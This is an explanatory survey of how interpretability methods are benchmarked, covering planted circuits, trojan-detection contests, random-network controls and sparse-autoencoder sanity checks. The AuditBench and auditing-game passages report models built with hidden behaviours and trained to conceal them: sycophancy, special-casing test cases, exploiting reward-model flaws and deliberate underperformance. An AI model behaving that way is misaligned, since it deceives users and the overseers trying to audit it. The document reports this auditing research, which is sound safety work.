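Each participant in the challenge picks a different paper and nobody ranks the results, so it is not a shared task in the strict sense. It loses the main advantage of central scoring, but it addresses two problems that MIB's leaderboard does not. Participants have a reason to tune the old method as carefully as the new one, which retrieval researchers often failed to do. The organisers also welcome negative results, which often go unreported in shared tasks. The weakness is that volunteers choose what to check, and they may prefer papers with public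 code and small models, leaving untested the claims about large models that take more compute to test.

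## Tests with answers planted in the model

Nobody knows which circuit GPT-2 uses to finish the sentence about Mary and John, so MIB's scores can only measure whether a proposed circuit reproduces the model's answers. Organisers can create an answer key by training a network to contain something they have chosen. They keep that choice secret and mark each submission against it.

Researchers have planted circuits in models, triggers that cause failures in image classifiers, and bad habits in chatbots. A planted circuit gives the organisers an answer key for how the model does its task. Triggers and habits concern what the model does, so an entrant may be able to discover them without looking inside it.

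### Networks trained to follow a known circuit

*InterpBench* (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024) presents 86 small transformers, the type of network used in language models, built to follow circuits specified in advance. The team based 85 of them on networks made with Tracr, a tool that translates a short program directly into a transformer's weights. The circuit of a Tracr network is certain, but most of its weights and activations are zero, so a method that works on it might fail on a network that learned from data. The team therefore trained new networks to copy the internal steps of the Tracr ones. The remaining network follows a simplified version of the circuit that researchers had proposed for the name task in GPT-2.

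The training uses the swaps from MIB's causal variable track. The trainer makes the same swap in the original program and in the matching part of the new network, then adjusts the network if the outputs differ.

An earlier version of this technique stopped there, so parts outside the intended circuit could still affect the output. Suppose the program computes 3x + 2, and the network has three parts, only one of which should affect the answer. The other two might add x and subtract x, which cancel out, so the network's answers are right and every swap in the first part has the expected effect. But overwriting just one of the other two changes the answer, so the network doesn't have the intended circuit. Gupta and colleagues fixed this by also overwriting parts outside the circuit during training and penalising any change in the output.

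They trained each of their 16 main models until it passed both kinds of swap on every validation example. As a further check, they replaced components with their average values, and this made a difference only for components in the circuit. When they set components to zero instead, some outside the circuit also mattered. They concede that the planted circuits may not be entirely true, but add that many researchers consider zeroing unreliable.

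Because the team knew which edges belonged to each circuit, it could score a method's ranking of the edges directly. The score (AUROC) is the probability that a randomly chosen edge from the circuit ranks above a randomly chosen edge from outside it. If two of a network's five edges are in the circuit and a method ranks them first and third, then five of the six pairs of one circuit edge and one outside edge are in the right order, and the score is 0.83. A perfect ranking scores 1, and a random one scores 0.5 on average.

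The team compared five methods on the 16 models. ACDC, which tests edges by overwriting them, did significantly better than subnetwork probing, which uses gradients to learn which components it can remove. A randomly chosen ACDC score from the 16 models had about a 74% chance of beating a randomly chosen subnetwork probing score. The two had scored about equally in earlier comparisons that used circuits found by human experts as the answer key. Edge attribution patching (EAP), which estimates each edge's effect from a single gradient, did poorly. A version that averages several gradients, which MIB calls EAP-IG-activations, was statistically indistinguishable from ACDC.

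This result is clearer than those the field had obtained with human-made answer keys, but planting the answers may have influenced it. The researchers found very small gradients in the trained networks, possibly because they had trained the networks to perfection on the swaps. Small gradients would put gradient-based methods at a disadvantage they may not have on ordinary models.

Gupta and colleagues regard the benchmark as a minimum standard, arguing that a method that can't find a circuit here won't find one in a large language model. The small gradients weaken that argument, since they could cause a method to fail here that would work elsewhere. Success is also hard to extrapolate, because each network is tiny and carries out a single algorithm. The team left out sparse autoencoders because networks this small have too few features to test them properly.

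### The planted model in MIB

MIB includes one planted model, which Mueller and colleagues trained in much the same way for the name task. They used it to check whether a method had found the whole circuit. The table shows scores on this known circuit next to CMD scores for GPT-2 on the same task. CMD is the distance between a circuit's behaviour and the full model's. The figures come from Arad and colleagues' shared-task results, except those for exact edge patching, which Mueller and colleagues report.

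| Method | Known circuit (higher is better) | CMD, GPT-2 (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| EAP-IG-activations | 0.81 | 0.03 |
| EAP, overwriting with averages | 0.78 | 0.29 |
| EAP, overwriting from the second prompt | 0.73 | 0.03 |
| EAP-IG-inputs | 0.71 | 0.03 |
| Random ranking | 0.44 | 0.75 |
| Exact edge patching | 0.28 | 0.02 |

EAP with averages beat EAP-IG-inputs on the known circuit, 0.78 to 0.71, but did far worse on CMD. Exact edge patching had the best CMD in the table but scored 0.28 on the known circuit, where a random ranking would score about 0.5. This means it tended to rank the true edges below the false ones. A shortage of examples may explain its poor result on Qwen, but a shortage should only make a ranking noisier and move the score towards 0.5, so something more systematic probably went wrong here.

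The table can't show that CMD rewards the wrong circuits, because its two columns describe different models. Mueller and colleagues point out that CMD overwrites components with values from the second prompt, so it favours methods that did the same when searching for the circuit. A fair test of CMD would compute both scores on the same planted model, but the published tables give only the known-circuit score for that model.

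The gap between 0.78 and 0.71 may not mean much either. The random ranking scored 0.44 instead of the expected 0.5 or so, so differences of that size can arise by chance. Results from a single model can also be misleading. On one of Gupta and colleagues' 16 models, ACDC lost to every method except plain EAP, so a benchmark containing only that model would have ranked one of the two best methods fourth out of five.

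### Finding triggers in an image classifier

A trojan is a fault that someone builds into a network so that a particular trigger produces a wrong answer. The competition at SaTML 2024 used an image classifier with 16 of them. For example, a picture containing a fork might make the classifier answer "cicada". *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) describes three types of trigger: a small image pasted into the picture, such as a smiley face; an everyday object, such as the fork; and a visual style applied to the whole picture, such as the texture of elephant skin.

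In the main contest, entrants knew the 12 triggers and had to show that their method could reveal them to someone who did not. For each trigger, they submitted ten images or captions generated by their method. The organisers showed these to 100 crowdworkers, who had to pick the trigger from eight options. Random guessing would succeed 12.5% of the time, and the best earlier method had reached 49%. According to MIT CSAIL's *Challenges and Prizes*, the organisers also required entrants' code, checked it before paying for the survey, and offered $4,000 for beating the record.

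Yun's team set a new record with an image generator trained to produce patches that push the classifier towards the wrong label, while steering them away from looking like that label. The contest had three other entries, and no method was best on every trigger.

Asking crowdworkers multiple-choice questions avoids the problem EXPLAINITA faced, since nobody has to decide whether two descriptions mean the same thing. But it also makes the task easier. A blurry image with prongs is enough for someone to pick "fork" from a list of eight, but might not be enough for them to think of a fork unprompted.

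In a second challenge, entrants were not given the list. The organisers had secretly planted four more object triggers (a spoon, a carrot, a chair and a potted plant), and each entrant could submit one guess per trigger. Of the five entries, two had all four triggers right, two had three, and one had only one. These results are better evidence than the survey's, because the entrants could not have tuned their methods to triggers they did not know.

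Both entries that found all four compared the altered classifier with a clean one. TextCAVs measured how sensitive each classifier was to each of a long list of concepts for a given label, then flagged the concepts that mattered only to the altered classifier. Yun's team also used differences between the two classifiers' predictions. This approach is sensible when a clean copy exists, for example when someone has modified a public model and the original is still available. An investigator looking for a fault that arose during a model's original training has no such copy. TextCAVs can also work without a clean copy if an expert rules out the irrelevant concepts by hand, but the contest did not test that.

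Style triggers remained hard to find, even though they worked on 82 to 100% of images. The object triggers in the main contest worked on only 31 to 43%, yet the available methods have together revealed all of them. How often a planted fault works is therefore a poor guide to how easily people can find it. Casper and colleagues suggest that current methods may be bad at showing styles, or that crowdworkers may not recognise a style when they see one. All four secret triggers were objects, so the success in finding them doesn't show whether the methods can reveal styles.

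### Hidden behaviours in chatbots

People investigating a chatbot usually have a vaguer problem, because they don't know what kind of fault to look for. To study this, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) created 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open language model, in *AuditBench*, each with one of 14 planted behaviours. One model agrees with users even when they are wrong, another argues against regulating AI, and another gives only positive feedback to people who say they work at Anthropic.

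The researchers planted each of 14 behaviours in two ways, by training models on example conversations that displayed it or on documents that described it. They then trained the models not to reveal the behaviour when asked, using either a weaker or a stronger method. This gave four versions of each behaviour, or 56 models in total.

An AI agent built on the small model Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each one. By default it could only chat with the model, but in 12 other configurations it had an extra tool. Black-box tools use only a model's inputs and outputs, while white-box tools read or change its internals. The agent ended each investigation by listing ten guesses, and another language model judged whether any described the planted behaviour. The researchers repeated this 16 times for every model and configuration.

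The default agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs, compared with 58.0% for an agent using the best tool. In this black-box tool, a helper model writes a varied batch of texts for the chatbot to continue and passes all the results to the agent. Two similar tools reached 53.2% and 51.6%. The basic versions of these three tools, which required the agent to write the inputs itself, were no better than the default.

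White-box tools helped only on models trained on documents and given the weaker training against disclosure, where they raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%, averaged over five tools. They made almost no difference on models trained on conversations and given the weaker training, and they lowered success by 3 to 4 percentage points on models given the stronger training. Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit on any group of models. The worst tool, which altered activations to make the chatbot more honest, cut overall success to 22.3%.

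Sheshadri and colleagues describe one case where a sparse autoencoder did help. On a model that opposed AI regulation, the default agent found the behaviour in 1 of 16 runs. With the autoencoder, which pointed to features about AI governance and criticism of government, it succeeded in 8. But two of the black-box tools succeeded in 15. The team had also developed its tools on this model and 11 others. All 12 had the weaker training against disclosure, so part of the white-box advantage on such models may come from this tuning.

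### Good tools that did not help

Sheshadri and colleagues had refined the tools using a less resource-intensive test of whether a tool's output contained useful evidence about the hidden behaviour. Tools that did well on that test did not always help the agent. The researchers call this the tool-to-agent gap and give three reasons for it.

The agent never used the basic text-completion tool in two-thirds of the runs that offered it. A noisy tool could also distract the agent. Chatbots altered to be more honest often admitted to faults they did not have, and the agent then spent its time on false leads. Even with good evidence, the agent could fail to form the right hypothesis. One planted behaviour was to cheat on impossible programming problems by writing code that handled only the test cases. The autoencoder found features related to the input and output formats of programming contests,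 but the agent then asked generic questions about puzzles and code.

This gap is a problem for any competition that scores an interpretability tool by its output alone, because the winning tool might be useless to the person or agent who has to act on its output. But scoring the whole investigation also measures the investigator's ability. A more capable agent might have understood the clue about programming contests, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect the gap to narrow as agents improve. The rankings could then change, perhaps in favour of white-box tools, whose output is harder to interpret. The agent can also be wrong nine times out of ten without penalty, which suits a tool that produces many leads.

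AuditBench automates the auditing game, in which the investigators were originally people. One group plants a behaviour in a model, and teams who don't know what it is try to find it. Sheshadri and colleagues recount that in a 2025 game by Marks and colleagues at Anthropic, three of four teams discovered that the model had a hidden objective of exploiting flaws in the scores used to train it. In another 2025 game, by Taylor and colleagues, the models deliberately underperformed on tests, and black-box access was not enough to identify them.

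AuditBench ranks black-box tools above white-box ones, but this ranking may not hold for every kind of hidden behaviour. A black-box tool can catch flattery because it appears in ordinary conversation, while a model that hides an ability gives few signs of it in its answers.

In human games, skilled people can combine tools and pursue a hunch. But four teams are too few to compare tools, and nobody can replay a game once they know the answer. Bricken and colleagues replaced the human teams with agents on the Anthropic model. AuditBench later extended this from one model to many, so researchers could see how much the results depend on how a behaviour was planted.

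### Traces of the planting

On AuditBench, success depended heavily on how the models were trained. Averaged over tools, the agent succeeded on 51.3% of runs with the easiest group of models, which were trained on documents and had the weaker training against disclosure. It succeeded on 22.2% of runs with the hardest group, which were trained on conversations and had the stronger training, and 9 of the 12 tools did worse than the default on that group. Both groups had the same 14 behaviours. A benchmark built only from the easiest group would have made most of the tools look useful.

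The best tool did especially well on models that had learned their behaviour from documents, with success rates above 80%. The tool gets the model to continue a piece of text, so it may have worked partly by bringing out the training documents. That would not help with a behaviour that had developed in some other way. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that planted behaviours may be easier to find than natural ones. They cite Minder and colleagues, who showed that training a model on a narrow topic makes easily readable changes to a small part of its internal representations.

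TrojAI, a programme of the US intelligence research agency IARPA, provides a longer record. From 2020, teams submitted detectors to identify whether a network contained a trojan, and the programme's testers ran them on networks hidden from the teams. The 24 rounds covered image classifiers, language models and other systems. The programme shows what can happen when teams compete for years on planted faults, though it was not an interpretability competition because the detectors didn't have to produce explanations.

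*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the programme's final report, reports that detectors easily overfitted to the networks supplied for training or to the peculiarities of one round. Many detectors worked well despite changes in a network's architecture, but were extremely sensitive to details such as the learning rate and the length of training. Those details come from how the testers made the networks, not from the trojan, so a detector that depends on them has learned a shortcut. A hidden test set made in the same way won't reveal this.

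The testers also chose which trojans to include. In one language-model round, they admitted a network only if its triggers worked more than 95% of the time. They later collected 12 networks with less reliable triggers and ran four detectors on them, all of which had perfectly separated the official clean and trojaned networks. The results varied widely, and the worst detector performed close to chance. This is a small sample, and in an earlier round on question answering, weaker trojans had typically lowered detectors' scores on the same measure by less than 0.05. But an organiser who discards every trojan that doesn't work reliably will tend to test methods on unusually clear faults.

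Planted faults can also be stranger than natural ones. In the SaTML contest, a carrot was the secret trigger for the unrelated label "drum". Casper and colleagues accept that real faults may not resemble trojans, and describe the benchmark as "a basic sanity check". Arbitrary pairings probably make a trojan easier to recognise, because the trigger stands out. A more typical fault is a classifier's reliance on grass to recognise cows, and grass is much less surprising to find.

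### Correct findings that are not in the key

A model can also have weaknesses that nobody planted. The TrojAI testers found that clean networks often had "natural trojans", such as an excessive reliance on a background, which an attacker could exploit in the same way as planted ones. Detectors reported these too, and the reports counted as false alarms under the rules even when the detector had found a real weakness.

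Something similar may have happened at SaTML. One entrant guessed that boxing gloves were the trigger that made the classifier answer "punching bag", but the planted trigger was a potted plant. The classifier could easily have learned to associate boxing gloves with punching bags from ordinary photographs, in which case the entrant's method had found a real feature of the model.

Language models add to the difficulty because many different inputs can lead to the same output. *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* (Maloyan, Verma and colleagues, 2024) reports that entrants in a 2023 contest could get the model to produce the planted outputs but recovered the intended triggers only about as well as random sampling did. AuditBench has the same weakness because its researchers did not remove Llama's existing habits, and an agent gets no credit for reporting one of them.

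If the planting worked, the answer key is correct about the faults it lists, but it is incomplete. Organisers can safely use it to measure how many planted faults a method finds. Using it to count a method's mistakes is riskier, because some apparent mistakes may be real faults that nobody planted.

### A network that learned something else

Sometimes the answer is planted in the training labels rather than in the model. In 2023 Stephen Casper, who later organised the SaTML competition, published two puzzles for interpretability researchers. Each was a trained network, and researchers had to work out the rule that had produced its training labels and how the network applied that rule. Casper wanted to see how researchers would do on problems they had not chosen themselves.

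The second puzzle was a small transformer that takes two whole numbers from 0 to 112 and outputs 0 or 1. Its outputs for all 12,769 possible pairs can be drawn as a black-and-white image of 113 by 113 squares. The transformer matched the true labels on 98.6% of the pairs.

Two researchers solved the puzzle, in a sense, after about 24 working hours. They found that the part of the transformer that decides how much weight to give each number hardly mattered, since the network was still right on 92.7% of pairs when they fixed those weights at their average values. In this simplified network, each of the two numbers adds something to each of two internal quantities, and the network answers 1 only if both quantities pass a threshold. The network had in effect stored the rough shape of the picture in four lists of numbers, and there was no sign of a mathematical formula.

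They tested their explanation on the full network by swapping activations wherever it implied that a swap should make no difference. With all the swaps made at once, the network still labeled about 94% of pairs correctly. This is good evidence that they had understood most of what the network did. But they could not name Casper's rule, and argued that nobody could recover it from the network because the network had never learned it.

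The solvers did not regard the missing rule as a loss, because they had wanted to understand the network and did not expect the rule to improve their predictions of its behaviour. Casper declared the puzzle solved "with an asterisk". He agreed that this was not a failure of interpretability in general, but still counted it as a limitation. Some researchers hope to learn new facts about the world by studying what networks have learned, and they can't learn the rule behind the data from a network that has only memorised the data's shape.

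A contest that scored entries only against the intended rule would have given this solution no credit, and might have rewarded someone who guessed the rule from the picture. Casper had trained the network on the right answers without controlling how it reached them. Gupta and colleagues' method avoids most of this problem because it trains the internal steps as well as the answers, then checks those steps with swaps. So far it has produced only very small networks, and the effects of zeroing their components leave some doubt about even those.

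## Control experiments: high scores without insight

A planted answer tests whether a method can find something that is there. Researchers also need a negative control, in which they run the method where there is nothing to find, typically on a network with random weights, which has learned nothing. If the method scores about as well there as on a trained network, its high score on the trained network is not evidence that anyone has understood that network.

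### Saliency maps of broken classifiers

A saliency map highlights the pixels that supposedly mattered most to an image classifier's answer. Researchers had proposed several methods for drawing such maps, and often judged the methods by whether the maps looked right. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) introduced two tests that do not rely on that judgment.

In the first test, the researcher replaces the classifier's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the last to the first, and redraws the map at each step. The map should change a great deal, because the classifier is losing everything it learned. In the second, the researcher trains a classifier on random labels and checks that the map no longer highlights the parts of the picture that matter for the real labels.

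Some methods produced maps that depended on neither the model nor the data it had learned from. Adebayo and colleagues compare this to edge detection, which traces the outlines in a picture without using a model. The outline of a bird looks like a good explanation for the answer "bird". *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) reports that only two of the tested methods fully passed. Many methods produced sensible-looking maps of a handwritten zero even for a classifier that had trained on random labels and could only guess. One method multiplies the classifier's sensitivity to each pixel by the pixel itself. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) reports that this method's maps kept the bird's outline however many layers were random. This is unsurprising, since the multiplication puts the picture back into the map.

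The tests gave researchers an easy-to-run check that a new method could fail, and they now run it on their own work, as in *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025). Passing it is only a minimum requirement, because a map can change with every change in the weights and still highlight the wrong pixels.

### Random labels for probes

Language researchers had a similar problem with probes. A probe is a small classifier that learns to predict some property, such as a word's part of speech, from a model's activations. High accuracy might mean that the model represents parts of speech, or it might only mean that the probe has memorised which words are usually verbs.

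Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, found a way to measure this. The researcher gives each distinct word a random part of speech and relabels the whole text to match, so that "walk" might be an adverb wherever it appears. The language model never learned these labels, so a probe that predicts them must have memorised them itself. Then

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

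Simple linear probes were more selective than small neural networks with similar accuracy. Hewitt and Liang compared probes to craftspeople, whose results depend partly on their own skill. Other researchers had compared them to thermometers, which only read off what is there.

Selectivity is still in use, and Barez and colleagues present it as the standard check on a probe's accuracy. Researchers also adapt the idea to test for other shortcuts. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predict whether patching in an activation from a model's written reasoning will succeed. Activations from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by recognising the position. One control therefore shuffles the success labels among activations from the same position. On the scale used, guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect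 probe scores 1. All 50 main probes beat this control, by an average of 0.28 on one model and 0.26 on the other.

Control tasks also have faults. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, point out that a word like "love" can be a noun or a verb in real text but has only one label in the control task. The control may therefore be too easy, since the best strategy is pure memorisation. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a probe that scored 94% on the real task and 74% on the control, making it the least selective of those compared. The paper's other experiments had suggested the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that success on the control comes only from the probe, since the model's representations may make random labels easier to learn.

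### Matching any algorithm to any network

Probes can only show that information is present. Interchange interventions, which MIB uses to score featurizers, are meant to test what the model does with that information. But *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that these scores are uninformative if there is no limit on the featurizer's complexity.

They call the featurizer an alignment map. It is a reversible function that re-expresses a layer's activations as a new list of numbers, some of which stand for the variables of a hypothesised algorithm. The theorem covers any algorithm and any network that both solve the same task. It guarantees that some alignment map gives a perfect score under four further conditions:

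- The possible inputs are countable, as texts and digital images are.
- Different inputs never produce the same activations in any layer.
- In every layer, for each possible answer, some activations would make the network give that answer.
- The network has room for the algorithm's variables in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.

These conditions are fairly mild. Sutter and colleagues prove that the second almost always holds for a transformer with random weights, if its numbers have unlimited precision. The third can fail in theory, but in practice language models seem able to produce every possible output.

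The proof uses a map that does the algorithm's work. In the earlier example, a researcher runs "17+25=" but swaps in the carry from "30+47=", so the answer should be 32. Different inputs have different activations, so an activation identifies its input. The proof chooses a map in which each number in the new list identifies the input by itself. This is possible because there are only countably many inputs and uncountably many real numbers. One of these numbers can then stand for the carry, since the carry can be worked out from the input.

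After the swap, the list has the serial number of 30+47 in the carry's place and the serial number of 17+25 everywhere else. No ordinary input produces this combination, so the map can be defined to turn it back into activations that make the network answer 32. Such activations exist by the third condition. The full proof repeats this layer by layer, using the spare neurons to record earlier variables.

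For this result, the network only has to keep its inputs distinct and be able to output 32, because the map computes that 32 is the right answer. The same construction would succeed with an algorithm that adds in a completely different way.

Sutter and colleagues describe such a map as an extreme form of overfitting, but the theorem does not show that anyone could find one from limited data, so they tried to learn maps in practice. In one experiment, a small network received four short lists of numbers and had to decide whether the first two lists matched if and only if the last two did. With linear maps, scores dropped sharply in the third layer, which seems to show where the network computes the answer. With more flexible maps, themselves small neural networks, the drop disappeared. The most complex maps scored over 80% even on a network with random weights. But scores for one hypothesis,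 in which the algorithm copies the first list, stayed near 50% with every kind of map. Sutter and colleagues attribute this to the limited capacity of their maps.

They also tested Pythia, a family of open language models, on completing sentences like the one about Mary and John. Their hypothesised algorithm had one variable, which recorded the order of the names. Of the four sizes they tested, from 31 to 410 million parameters, only the two largest learned the task. Flexible maps scored 100% on all four models with random weights, but scored lower on the two smallest after training. The most complex map was nearly perfect at every stage of training, even before the largest model began to learn the task around step 3,000, so its score does not measure how the model does the task.

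The linear maps' score on the largest model rose roughly in line with the model's own ability, so restricting the featurizer does make the score somewhat more meaningful. However, linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model's accuracy on the task. They could also miss information if models store some of it in non-linear ways. Other researchers have found days of the week arranged in a circle and numbers along a helix. This is the dilemma in the paper's title, and Sutter and colleagues advise researchers to settle it case by case.

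Testing on new inputs also helps. The flexible maps failed when the training and test sentences used different names. MIB's private name items also use new names, so they should expose such a map. But an ordinary held-out test is not always enough, because other learned maps worked on unseen examples. The winning featurizers of 2025 were more flexible than the baseline, and the competition did not run them on random networks.

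### The dead salmon

In 2009 a group of neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. The standard analysis found spots in the salmon's brain whose activity appeared related to the photographs. A scan contains thousands of spots, and the researchers had tested each one separately. If 10,000 spots contain only noise and each has a 5% chance of looking significant, about 500 will. The usual remedy is to require stronger evidence when making many comparisons, and the group had left this correction out to show why it is needed.

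Méloux and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, argue that interpretability has the same problem in a form that is harder to fix. They ran 300 sentences from film reviews through BERT with random weights and found activation patterns that correlated with whether the review was positive. Correcting for the number of comparisons would remove these correlations, but it would not remove results that are far better than guessing and still no better than the same method gets on a random network.

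For those, they propose a direct test. The researcher makes B copies of the network with random weights, applies the same method to each, and calculates

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as high as the real one) / (B + 1)

If 3 of 100 random networks match or beat the trained one, p is 4/101, or about 0.04. With 20 random networks, the smallest possible p is 1/21, just under the usual threshold of 0.05, so the test need not take much compute.

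Méloux and colleagues tested whether probes on BERT could be distinguished from probes on 100 random networks. Probes for the sentiment of film reviews did much better than guessing at every layer of BERT, but the test could not distinguish them from probes on random networks at any layer. This does not show that BERT fails to represent sentiment, because the probes had only 1,000 sentences and their advantage grew in the later layers. Probes for parts of speech passed the test only in the middle layers.

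A third experiment, in which probes predicted the latitude and longitude of places from Pythia's activations, shows why the choice of control matters. This time, the random networks kept the trained embeddings, the lists of numbers with which the model first represents each token. A probe on the embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variation in location. After the embeddings had passed through random layers, the figure fell to about 38%. The trained model's last layers did better than the random ones by a small but statistically very clear margin. Most of the information about location was therefore already in the embeddings, but a comparison with guessing would have made it look as if the model had computed a map of the world in its layers.

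Random networks do not help researchers choose between equally good explanations. In a small example from Méloux and colleagues, a system copies its input, 0 or 1, to two components, A and B, and outputs 1 if either of them is 1. A alone reproduces the output perfectly when B is switched off, and B alone does the same when A is switched off. Both circuits are faithful, and they are the same size, so a preference for smaller circuits cannot separate them. A different experiment can. If the researcher sets A to 1 when the input is 0, the real system outputs 1, which the circuit with only B cannot predict. Only the circuit with both components passes all such tests. In a large network, nobody knows in advance which experiments will separate the rival explanations, so Méloux and colleagues want researchers to report every explanation that fits.

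They also anticipate the objection that better methods will solve the problem, and reply that many of the improvements so far have been statistical controls under other names. They agree with engineers who judge an explanation by its usefulness, but warn that a test of usefulness can also produce false positives if nobody runs a control. They exempt exploratory work, whose purpose is to suggest hypotheses.

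### Sparse autoencoders on random networks

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) applied this kind of control to sparse autoencoders (SAEs) in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of those models with random weights. They sampled 100 features from each SAE. A language model described each feature from examples of text that activated it, then used the description to judge whether the words marked in other examples were the ones that activated the feature.

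In many settings, the descriptions scored about as well for random models as for trained ones, and the gap was smaller in large models than in small ones. Common measures of how accurately the SAE reproduces the activations were also similar for random and trained models. The description scores still carried some information. They were little better than chance when Heap and colleagues fed a trained model a new random list of numbers every time a token appeared, so that no word had a consistent representation.

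This last control helps explain the main result. In a random network, each word still starts from the same list of numbers every time, and the random layers preserve much of the difference between words. If an activation is a sum of a few features, multiplying it by a random matrix gives a sum of the same few features pointing in new directions. An SAE can therefore find a feature for the word "papers" in a network that has learned nothing. The description "responds to the word 'papers'" is then correct and its high score is justified, but the score is not evidence that the network learned anything.

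Heap and colleagues found a difference between trained and random models by measuring how many different tokens activate each feature. In trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, including one feature related to economic development and business. In random models, features at every depth mostly responded to only one or a few tokens. They conclude that SAEs may well find learned features in trained models, but that the usual average scores do not show this.

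Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, randomised the SAE instead of the model. They first made artificial activations from 3,200 known features, with about 20 active at a time. When some features were much more common than others, as in real models, four kinds of SAE each reproduced about 71% of the variation in the activations. Three of them found only 7 to 9% of the true features, almost all of them common ones. The fourth found 43%, a difference that the reproduction scores did not show.

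They then trained SAEs on a real model, Gemma-2-2B, while holding part of each SAE at or near its random starting values. The headline results were close:

| Test | Fully trained SAE | Partly random SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting activations from descriptions | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Recognising a concept from a single feature | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Changing one fact without changing others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

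The second test is especially easy to pass by luck. Each SAE had 73,728 features, and the researcher picks the one that best separates, say, positive reviews from negative ones. With so many features to choose from, one can score well by chance, as the best of many guessers did earlier.

The "partly random" SAEs could still learn a lot, however. In the version that did best overall, training could turn each feature's direction by up to 37 degrees from its random start, enough to determine a component as large as 0.6 of the direction's length. The versions with completely frozen parts did clearly worse on some tests. They scored about 0.6 on changing single facts and reproduced about 60% of the variation in activations, while a fully trained SAE reproduced 85%. The experiment shows that the tests are bad at detecting how much an SAE has learned, but not that random SAEs are as good as trained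 ones.

*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) supports this reading with two controls, run on all six tests in SAEBench, a popular set of SAE benchmarks. The first control, a completely random SAE, scored well below the real one on every test. It still got 0.744 on recognising concepts, which could pass for a weak but meaningful result if nobody knew what a random SAE scores. The second control kept the real SAE's features but shuffled the directions they write back into the model. This made no difference on three of the tests, including the one based on descriptions, because they measure only when a feature is active. It made a large difference on the other three, which use features to change something. A researcher who wants to know whether features affect the model should therefore ignore the three tests where shuffling made no difference.

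Defenders of SAEs can also cite their use in steering, which changes a model's behaviour by turning features up or down and depends on choosing the right ones. Heap and colleagues cite a 2024 paper by Makelov, which reports that SAE features matched features found with labelled data for steering a model on the name task. Steering results are better evidence of usefulness than a description score, but they need a control too. In Korznikov and colleagues' test of changing single facts, a training procedure also selected which features to swap, and the partly random SAEs did as well as the trained ones.

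### Subtracting the control score

Hewitt and Liang's subtraction works for almost any interpretability score. In the 2025 competition, the simpler of the two winning featurizers scored 84 on finding the continent of a city, and the older method, DAS, scored 75. Suppose someone had also trained both on a copy of the model with random weights, and the featurizer had scored 70 and DAS 40. These control scores are invented.

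| Method | Trained model | Random weights (invented) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simpler extension | 84 | 70 | 14 |
| DAS | 75 | 40 | 35 |

The ranking of the two methods reverses. Most of the winner's score would have come from what the featurizer can do on any network, while almost half of DAS's score would have come from something in the trained network.

Plain subtraction penalizes the method with the higher control score, which could have gained at most 30 points. Dividing each difference by the largest possible gain corrects for this. The winner then gets 14/30, or 0.47, and DAS gets 35/60, or 0.58, so DAS is still ahead, but by much less.

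Neither calculation measures only understanding. Part of a random network's score can reflect real structure, as with the SAE features for single words, so subtracting that score removes a correct finding along with the spurious ones. Subtraction is appropriate for studying what the model learned, but not for studying what information its activations contain. The ranking also depends on the control scores. If they had been 60 and 55, the newer method would have stayed ahead, 24 to 20.

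## Designing an interpretability competition

A winning score in an interpretability competition shows that the method did well on certain models and certain tests in one year. The organiser needs several further steps to support the broader claim that the method helps people find out how an unfamiliar language model produces its behaviour.

### From a score to a conclusion

Psychologists have the same problem with intelligence tests, and they study it under the name of validity theory. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2026), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, apply the theory to machine learning benchmarks by splitting the path from score to conclusion into steps, each with its own conditions. For an interpretability contest, four of their steps would look like this:

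| Step | What the organiser concludes | What can break it |
|---|---|---|
| Generalization | The method would score about the same on new models built in the same way | Too few models, or too much feedback from the test |
| Extrapolation | It would also do well on models built in other ways | The method detects traces of the planting |
| Conceptualization | Doing well on these tests means understanding the model | Entrants can win without an explanation |
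| Decision | People should use the method, say to check a model before release | Users can't act on its output |

The psychometrician Michael Kane compared such steps to the spans of a bridge, since a single failure can bring down the conclusion. Organisers should therefore work on the weakest step, which in interpretability is probably conceptualization, because circuits have won by exaggerating a behaviour and flexible featurizers can score perfectly on networks that have learned nothing. A larger test set would strengthen only the generalization step.

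Freiesleben and Zezulka also recommend narrowing the conclusion to fit the evidence. ImageNet rankings carry over to other images better than accuracies do, so they would draw conclusions only about the order of the models. The organiser of an interpretability competition may have to conclude only that method A finds more planted behaviours of the kinds tested than method B.

Poor results need to be interpreted as carefully as good ones. In the Fragile Families Challenge of 2017, 160 submissions used years of family surveys to predict how teenagers' lives had turned out. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing the average, the best score was 0.23 for material hardship and 0.03 for a lay-off. Before concluding that lives are unpredictable, one has to rule out that the entries were too alike, the sample was too small or the survey had missed something important. It is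 similarly unclear why no method found the carry variable in MIB. An organiser can reduce this doubt by including some mechanisms that are known to be present.

### One round from start to finish

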